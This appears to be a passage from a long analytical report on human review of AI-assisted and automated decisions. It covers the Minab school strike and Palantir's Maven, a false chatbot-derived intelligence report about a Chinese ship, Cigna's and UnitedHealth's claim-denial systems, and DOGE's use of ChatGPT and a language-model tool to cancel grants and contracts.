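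In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published the full inquiry by 24 September, when *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) described the inquiry's reported conclusions, and it apparently has not done so since. Most of what outsiders know about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials.

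### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the building as part of the IRGC compound. The Washington Post (2026) found that the building gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears in images from 2017. The school also had a public website, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

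According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after it became a school, but nobody corrected the entry.

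Officers at Central Command used outdated DIA data to create the target coordinates for the strike, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Their target-development software had alerts that prompted them to re-verify old intelligence. Three people told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these alerts, and two of them said the reason was "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams reports that the commanders did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war.

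If this account is right, the software gave a sound warning and people overrode it, which is the opposite of automation bias. But an old entry is not necessarily wrong, and if most of the targets carried the same alert, it gave commanders no reason to check the school first. This seems quite possible, since target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

The target still had to pass a human review. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites interviews with former military officials, who said reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, they could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Nobody has established whether they did.

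The military also has an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

Albergotti writes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military, but this depends on how outdated the information was. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The school's separate entrances and play area were already visible by then. The reviewers may therefore have had a picture of the school, labelled as a naval base, and either not studied it or not recognised what it showed. No public account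 gives the time they spent on the school or the number of targets they rejected that week.

### Maven and the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour

The main software for planning these strikes was the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because analysts had far more drone footage than they could watch. The system now combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications on one map.

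Baker's *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on the bureaucracy of targeting, draws on public demonstrations and training material to describe the Maven workflow. An operator needs three clicks to turn a point on the map into a formal detection. The target then moves across columns on a screen, one for each stage of the decision. Maven ranks the available pairings of a weapon with an aircraft, ship or other launcher, and an officer picks one. Depending on who is using it, the system then sends the target to another officer for approval or moves it on to the strike.

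Before Maven, staff had to search eight or nine separate systems and move the results between them by hand. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called the change "revolutionary" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A single screen could make some errors easier to see by putting conflicting information side by side. It could not have done so for the school if the 2019 note was in a tool that nobody had connected to it.

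Accounts differ on how much Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, contributed to the targeting. Palantir added language models to its software in late 2024. Baker says these models summarise documents and answer questions, while older computer-vision software detects the targets. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A language model could have produced such a list by searching existing records, so the two accounts may describe different parts of the work.

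The Army tested Maven from 2020 in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to Baker, twenty soldiers using it handled as much targeting work as roughly 2,000 people had done during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people share them equally, each decision gets

20 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds.

The group as a whole would make a decision every 3.6 seconds. If a second person had to approve each one, the two would have 72 seconds between them. At the same rate, 2,000 people would have two hours for each decision. About 333 people would be needed to give every decision the twenty minutes the benefits officer needed for a proper check.

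These figures describe an exercise goal, not the work that led to the strike on the school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article about a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the US campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. Even if only 20 people had divided up the targets and prepared them all during that day, they would have had almost 29 minutes for each. The actual number of staff is not public, and they had selected many of the targets long before.

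Staff still worked under time pressure. Bloomberg's sources said that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left them far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. With Maven, they reportedly did in minutes what had once taken hours. The campaign slowed after its opening, but the White House still counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

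### What caused the mistake

Some accounts blame reliance on AI. Chennamkulath reports that officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg it found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Erfan reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and that it raised no flag for the school. If Erfan is right, those staff made an omission error.

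This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the software did issue alerts. Maven and the software that issued the alerts may have been separate systems, or the alerts may have reached the commanders but not the staff who were relying on Maven. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If Bloomberg's sources and Palantir are both right, staff were relying on a check that the company had never promised to provide.

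Others think people failed to maintain the data. Officials told the New York Times in March that the mistake was probably human error and not the result of new technology. Albergotti's sources said the school was probably on a list that the United States had built up over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Klare, however, cites a preliminary assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated list. Both accounts could be true if Maven took an old entry and ranked it for attack.

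*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the strike with two earlier ones in Afghanistan, which hit a medical facility in 2015 and a group of misidentified people in 2021. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

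Officials have reasons to favour one explanation over another. Those who promote AI in the Pentagon would rather blame an old database, while commanders who approved the target may find it convenient to blame the software.

A former Pentagon official blamed cuts to the staff who protect civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had shrunk the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which stopped updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Erfan, again relying on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command's own team for reducing civilian harm went from ten people to one, and that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Yet Wes Bryant, who joined the center in 2024, told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date. The cuts removed one chance to find the school, but the staff had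 not found it before the cuts either.

Baker argues that the delays Maven removed had been a form of checking. While staff moved information between systems, waited for replies or disagreed about a target, somebody had a chance to notice that its official description was out of date. An organisation that measures only speed will see this time as waste.

Baker's best evidence is US lieutenant colonel John Fyfe's study of the air operations centre that directed urgent strikes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When British officers led a shift, they took extra time to weigh the risks again before approving a strike, and their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage. But they also worked under stricter rules of engagement, which may explain their record better than the extra time does.

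Baker also cites Marc Garlasco, who ran high-value targeting for the Pentagon in 2003. Garlasco recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders through what was then the fastest American targeting process, and none killed the intended person. The bombs landed where they were aimed, but the intelligence was wrong. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to get better intelligence.

The same objection applies to Minab. The entry stayed wrong for about ten years, through several unhurried reviews, because the reviewers apparently never compared it with an up-to-date source. The bypassed alerts fit Baker's argument much better, because the process included a prompt to stop and check again, and commanders reportedly skipped it to save time.

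On the evidence so far, the outdated entry is the best-established cause, and haste probably removed the last good chance to correct it. AI's contribution is much less clear. Military records could help distinguish between these explanations.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on AI | Logs showing that Maven proposed the school, or that staff skipped a check because Maven raised no flag | Logs showing that officers took it from the old list and never relied on Maven to check it |
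| Poor upkeep of data | Many similar errors in a random sample of old entries | Few errors in the rest of the database |
| Staff cuts | Cases in which the former team caught errors like this one | Evidence that the former team reviewed the Minab entry and passed it |
| Loss of delay | Fewer wrong targets in slower campaigns that used equally old data | Commanders bypassing the same alerts when they had plenty of time |

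The random sample would be useful whatever the cause. The school strike became known because it killed so many children. If the military misidentified an empty warehouse, the mistake might never become public. If 1% of the 13,000 targets were wrong, for example, there would be 130 errors.

### Several reviews of one source

NATO made a very similar mistake in 1999, before Maven existed. During its air campaign over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. *Kill Chain* retells the case from a book by Jon Lindsay, who served as a US Navy intelligence officer in the campaign.

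The commander, General Wesley Clark, had demanded 2,000 targets. The CIA proposed a Yugoslav government office that handled military supplies. CIA analysts had the office's street address but no coordinates, so they worked out a position from three outdated maps. The position they chose was 440 metres from the office, at a site where the Chinese embassy had recently moved. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database of facilities did not include it.

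Several reviews then failed to catch the error, because each relied on the one before. Lindsay calls this circular reporting, in which a growing pile of documents "created the illusion of multiple validations". On the night of the attack, an intelligence analyst phoned headquarters with doubts. When asked specifically about harm to civilians, he could not name a concern, and the strike went ahead. He would have needed to know what was in the building, which the reviews had failed to establish.

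Suppose three reviewers each have a 60% chance of noticing a wrong location, and each uses a different source. The chance that all three miss it is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%.

But if all three reviewers look up the location in the same database, and the database is wrong, they will all miss the error. Adding more reviewers who rely on the same database does not help. One call to the State Department would have been more useful than all the reviews of the CIA's file.

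*27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* also compares Belgrade with Minab. In both cases, someone in the US government had the right information, but it was missing from the database the reviewers used. The Belgrade case makes it easier to believe that the Minab strike could have happened without AI. It also suggests why faster software can make such errors more common. If Maven lets staff process ten times as many entries and nobody improves the database, they will process ten times as many wrong ones.

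### AI checks and the September hearing

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people have missed, according to Erfan. The Pentagon also announced an initiative on agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person.

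Checking outside sources would probably have caught the Minab error. According to Albergotti, even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. A tool that only rechecks the military's own file might flag the entry as old, but it would not show that the building had changed.

Someone also has to act on a new flag, and CNN's sources say commanders had already bypassed one set of warnings. The military could require a named officer to resolve each flag before the target moves to the next stage. That would slow the process, especially with many false alarms. If the tool works well, staff may also come to treat targets without a flag as verified.

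Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The school strike supports their doubts about approval, since people had reviewed the building repeatedly. It supports the concern about speed less clearly, because most of those reviews took place before there was any rush.

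The number of people who depend on Maven keeps growing. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A wrong entry can mislead everyone who uses the system, though a correction can also reach them all.

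### The report on the Chinese ship

The error about the Chinese ship began with a new report rather than an old database. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives a detailed summary.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

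American forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

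The standard format apparently made the report look like ordinary intelligence work. Readers normally assume that an analyst has compared the sources before writing such a report. A note that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted someone to open the manifest sooner.

This check worked because officials went back to the evidence. If they had only reread the finished report, they might have found nothing wrong, since a false claim about cargo can be clear and consistent. They also had access to evidence that was good enough to expose the mistake. At Minab, by contrast, an officer who opened the official database would have found the same wrong classification.

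The circumstances probably helped too. The officials were dealing with one ship, not a thousand targets in a day. Intercepting a ship takes time, and they could still cancel the operation after the aircraft had taken off. They also had a strong reason to be careful, because boarding a Chinese ship by force could have led to a conflict with China.

These are only likely reasons, because CNN did not explain what made officials look again. They may have followed a routine procedure, or one person may have found the claim suspicious. If the check was routine, it came very late, after the report had circulated and aircraft had taken off. It would have been easier and much safer for the analyst to check the report before sending it. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no common standard for verifying the systems' output.

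CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and its report did not give the ship's destination, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes. Public accounts do not identify the chatbot or explain how much the analyst checked. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so the story's only sources are four anonymous people.

It is also unclear how many similar false reports have circulated, and one caught error does not show what share officials catch. If officials looked closely only because the ship was Chinese, a similar report about a small cargo ship from a less powerful country might have led armed troops to board it.

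## Insurance claims denied in batches

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, reportedly denied claims by the thousand without opening a patient's file, whereas the officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship went back to the evidence behind a single report. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal company records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes both the figure and the description.

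### How PxDx works

PxDx is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". A claim contains one code for what the patient's doctor did and another for the diagnosis. Cigna has a list of the diagnoses that it thinks justify each test or treatment. If the codes on a claim match the list, the software approves payment. Otherwise, it marks the claim for denial as not "medically necessary" and sends it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.

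Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these denials electronically in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. That is 0.2 seconds per claim, compared with the reported average of 1.2 seconds. Neither figure means that a doctor looked at every claim, since an average time per claim can be calculated even for a batch signed unread.

A few doctors signed most of the denials. One denied about 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. Denying 121,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes about 40 hours, or roughly an hour per working day. Spending five minutes on each claim would take more than 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

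Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the system, said Cigna wanted it because denying a claim for a cheap test in the ordinary way cost more than paying the bill. In an ordinary denial, a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, which former executives said can cost a few hundred dollars.

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time, it paid every claim for the test without review. The company estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If an ordinary review cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials would save. Cigna added the test, which at that cost made financial sense only if the doctors did not review the claims in the ordinary way.

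### Cigna's account

Cigna told ProPublica that it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. The company said the process applies only after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care. Cigna also said it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them.

The company gave more detail in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which Cigna and the patients suing it each describe the case. Cigna says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and approved the denial if they agreed with it. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other figure. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

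Cigna argues that its doctors could work quickly because they relied on coverage policies drawn from published research. If a policy covers a test for five conditions and the claim lists a sixth, a doctor may have little to add. Even so, 1.2 seconds is hardly enough to read two codes and compare them with a policy. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, doubts that the company built PxDx to approve claims, because it was already paying them.

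A diagnosis code also leaves out the doctor's reasons for ordering a test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a doctor would have used a blood test to find one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

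The first doctor might have approved the claim after reading about the bone pain. But the second doctor's letter cited van Terheyden's records and still reached the wrong conclusion, so opening the file would not have prevented every wrong denial.

### Why the signature matters

Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, also use software to block payment for claims with clerical errors in their codes, but ProPublica notes that this software does not reject claims on medical grounds. A finding that care was "not medically necessary" is a medical opinion, and many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer can deny it for that reason.

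Where such a rule applies, the insurer may not refuse payment on medical grounds without a doctor's review. The review is therefore part of the insurer's authority to deny the claim, just as the notice letter was part of the benefits officer's authority.

A doctor's signature on a denial is supposed to show that the doctor reviewed the claim. With batch approval, one click can sign 50 denials that the doctor has not read, and an auditor who checks only for signatures will not detect the missing reviews.

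Suppose 95% of the denials PxDx proposes are medically sound. If doctors sign all 300,000 without reading them, they will be right 285,000 times, and 15,000 patients will wrongly have to pay. But if the law requires a doctor's judgement for each claim, all 300,000 denials lack it, including the sound ones.

State rules differ in how clearly they describe the review. California's insurance regulations call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation", and Dave Jones, a former state insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that a review lasting seconds could hardly comply. Maryland requires the insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible in each case, which its regulator said would be difficult if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output. A former official who helped conceive PxDx said the team had worried about a "legal gray zone", but Cigna's lawyers approved the idea.

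The patients suing Cigna also rely on section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, which they read as requiring licensed physicians, not computers, to determine medical necessity. A signature alone can more easily satisfy a rule about who decides than one about what that person must consider.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying care as medically unnecessary and requires a clinician to consider the patient's history and circumstances. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. But many employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, generally prevents state insurance laws from applying to those plans.

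A regulator would need to compare review times and denial rates from before and after these laws took effect to find out whether they have changed practice. Insurers do not normally publish review times, and the PxDx figures came from internal records. The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth are unlikely to help, because the named plaintiffs' denials date from before 2025.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

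The dispute at UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, is about pressure on staff who follow patients through their care. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses the nH Predict tool for patients who go to a nursing home for rehabilitation after a hospital stay and who have Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. The tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

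UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the company's process. About 1,500 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, follow patients during their stays. They can approve more days but cannot deny them. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a patient still qualifies, one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, decides. UnitedHealth says these doctors examine each patient's clinical information and do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use the prediction to plan for discharge and to help set the date of the next review, but the company says the schedule depends on their own clinical judgement.

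Even if this account is right, the prediction could affect coverage through the timing of reviews, because each review can end it. If each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending a patient's coverage, the chance that this happens at some point is 27% with three reviews and 52% with seven.

Reporters at STAT, a health news site, gave a different account of how naviHealth used the tool. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports that they found the company told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and later within 1%. The reporters also found that physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm when employees argued that a patient needed longer. STAT's own summary, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, adds that employees who strayed too far from the predictions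 could lose their jobs.

The summary describes the 1% as an overall target, so some patients could presumably stay longer if others left sooner. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, or 340 days in total. The target allows only 3.4 extra days across all 20. If one patient needs five more days, the coordinator must miss the target or shorten someone else's stay. The coordinator may therefore know what a patient needs and still have a reason not to approve it.

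The Pulitzer Prizes' *Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT* reproduces one of STAT's reported cases, that of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm predicted that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, so her case is not evidence of how UnitedHealth treated its own members.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding does not isolate the effect of nH Predict, because naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time.

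| | Cigna's PxDx | UnitedHealth's nH Predict |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | A proposed denial | A predicted length of stay |
| Who makes the denial final | A medical director | A medical director |
| Time per denial | 1.2 seconds on average; Cigna disputes this | Unknown |
| What the doctor reviews | Codes, policy and basic claim data, according to Cigna; nothing, according to former staff | The patient's clinical information, according to UnitedHealth |
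| Reported pressure on staff | Monthly counts of cases cleared | Target of staying within 1% of predicted days |
| How often doctors reject the output | Unknown | Unknown |

### The two lawsuits

Neither case has gone to trial, and under the current schedules neither will before late 2027. The accounts of how the insurers' doctors made their decisions are therefore still allegations.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claim that Cigna had improperly denied them benefits, because none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also agreed that three of them lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper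 claim denial lawsuit*. But he let others pursue claims of unfair competition and of breach of Cigna's duty to act in members' interests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he did so because Cigna's own terms required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care.

Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the same filing, the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their argument for a class action by 29 October 2026, with Cigna's reply due in January 2027. A class action would let the two plaintiffs sue on behalf of many others whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

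The lawsuit against UnitedHealth began in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter. UnitedHealth acknowledges that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies using nH Predict to refuse care to anyone.

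In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the design of the nH Predict tool, the evaluation of coordinators and medical directors, and the work of its internal AI review board. It deferred the question of whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In September, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). This doctrine restricts lawsuits that would in effect change rates filed with a regulator.

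In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. At the September hearing, the court asked both sides to propose new dates, so these dates may have changed.

Both cases depend heavily on the insurers' promises that clinicians would decide. If the plaintiffs win, they may establish that the insurers broke those promises, but not how many denials were medically wrong.

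### What appeals can show

Muney and other former Cigna executives point out that patients can appeal. But Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PxDx denials, and many patients would rather pay a few hundred dollars than spend months arguing. Howrigon said that from a cost perspective it makes sense for an insurer to deny everything and "see which ones come back on appeal". According to PBS, federal data for 2021 show that insurers denied more than 49 million claims and that about 0.2% of those denials were appealed.

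Appeals are also a poor measure of how often denials are wrong. News stories and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter traces this figure to the lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers was more cautious in a 2023 letter to Cigna, reported by ProPublica, writing that if Cigna's reversal rate was anything like the 80% rate for another kind of denial, PxDx was making people pay for care that their insurance should cover.

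Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. If every appeal reaches the right answer, the share of all denials that are wrong must lie between

*ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*).

In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval of care. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. At rates of 12% and 80%, the share of wrong denials could range from 9.6%, if every denial nobody appealed was right, to 97.6%, if every such denial was wrong. The same calculation with the figures alleged in the nH Predict lawsuit gives a range of 0.18% to 99.98%.

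People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the success rate of appeals higher than the true error rate. But a frail patient in a nursing home may have a strong case and nobody to help with the paperwork. Some appeals succeed only because a doctor sends missing records, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the information available. Other appeals fail when they should succeed, as van Terheyden's first did.

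An insurer could estimate its error rate much better by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. If they found that 60 of 500 PxDx denials were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 12%, give or take about 3 percentage points. At twenty minutes per case, the review would take about 167 hours, compared with the roughly 100 hours that Cigna's doctors spent on all 300,000 denials, by ProPublica's figures.

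## Cancelled grants and face recognition arrests made without checking the legal grounds

An insurer that needs a doctor's review before it can deny a claim has no authority to deny one without it. Officials can lack legal grounds for a decision because they have no power to make it, or because they have the power but not the facts it requires. A federal judge found that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting group, had no legal power to cancel the more than 1,400 humanities grants they cancelled in 2025. Police have the power to arrest a thief, but only if they have good enough reason to think they have the right person, and some US departments have relied on face recognition software to supply that reason.

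More investigation can sometimes supply a missing fact. It cannot give an official a power that the law has given to someone else.

### How DOGE cancelled the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museums and documentary films. Outside experts assess each application, a council advises the chair, and the chair decides whether to fund it. Congress gave the chair that power in 1965.

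In March 2025, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, began going through grants that the endowment had awarded under President Biden. Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the groups that sued over the cancellations, has published some of the documents that the court released in March 2026 (ACLS, 2026). According to the court record, Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told the chatbot to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in under 120 characters.

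The question did not define DEI, and the phrase "relate at all" could cover most history projects, since most are about some group of people. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that the chatbot answered yes for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust and for building improvements at an archive of Indigenous languages in Alaska.

One person could read 1,400 of these short answers in under two hours, since at 120 characters each they total about 28,000 words. Reading the applications themselves, at an hour each, would take 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. DOGE finished within a few weeks, and the cancellation letters went out in early April.

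The endowment's acting chair, Michael McDonald, had the legal power to decide. His staff had assessed for themselves how closely the grants related to DEI, and he told the DOGE employees by email that many of the grants looked harmless. But he also wrote that the decision was theirs. DOGE staff prepared the letters and sent them under his name. McDonald could in principle have refused, although Trump had removed the previous chair only weeks before.

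In most of the cases so far, a person with authority approved a machine's output too easily, but in this case that person left the decision to people without authority, who used a machine.

### What the court decided

Judge Colleen McMahon temporarily blocked some of the cancellations in July 2025 and ruled against the government in May 2026. According to PBS, she held that the government had violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no lawful authority to cancel the grants. She called the cancellations based on DEI "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination".

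These are separate faults. If McDonald had read every application and made each decision himself, he would have fixed the problem of authority, but he still could not lawfully have cancelled a grant to punish a viewpoint. DOGE would have lacked the power to cancel grants even if it had chosen them by a neutral rule.

The accuracy of the labels therefore made little difference to the result. DOGE was not entitled to cancel a grant just because ChatGPT had correctly labelled it as related to DEI, and when the label was wrong, a museum or film-maker lost a grant for a reason that did not apply. The government could not have avoided responsibility by blaming ChatGPT, since officials wrote the question and acted on the answers.

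The government has wide freedom to choose what it funds. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law directing the arts endowment to consider "decency" when awarding grants. But the Court said that using subsidies to penalise disfavoured viewpoints would be a different case. An agency has more room to set new priorities for future grants than to take back money because of the views it associates with a project.

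The plaintiffs also challenged the closing of NEH offices and programmes. That part of the dispute went to appeal, and ACLS gave 29 May 2026 as the date for arguments. In a separate case, a Massachusetts judge ruled that the government cannot end awarded grants solely because of the president's current priorities. On 3 November 2026 she refused to put her ruling on hold, according to Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*. Later that month the Supreme Court declined to hear a dispute over cancelled research grants at the University of California, as CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports. Declining a case does not mean that the Court agrees with the lower court's decision.

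### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

DOGE also used AI to look for contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of healthcare or government procurement, wrote the tool. ProPublica reported that he finished the first version on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

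An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA says it has 76,000 contracts, so it would have had to review more than 2,500 a day to meet the deadline. Lavingia told ProPublica that reviewing so many was "not really possible", even with code.

The tool used a language model in two passes, first to extract basic information from a contract, such as its value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel it. In both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or roughly 1,700 words. ProPublica examined the code and found that the instructions said to spare "core medical/benefits" work without defining the term or explaining what made a consultant "necessary". The tool listed more than a thousand contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

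By then, OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text. Emptywheel's *ProPublica Explains How DOGE’s AI Cut Support for Veterans Care*, a commentary on the investigation, reports that Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. It adds that the instructions excluded "psychosocial support" from the definition of direct patient care but protected safety audits of medical equipment. The model could therefore rate a contract for suicide prevention as less essential than one for inspecting scanners.

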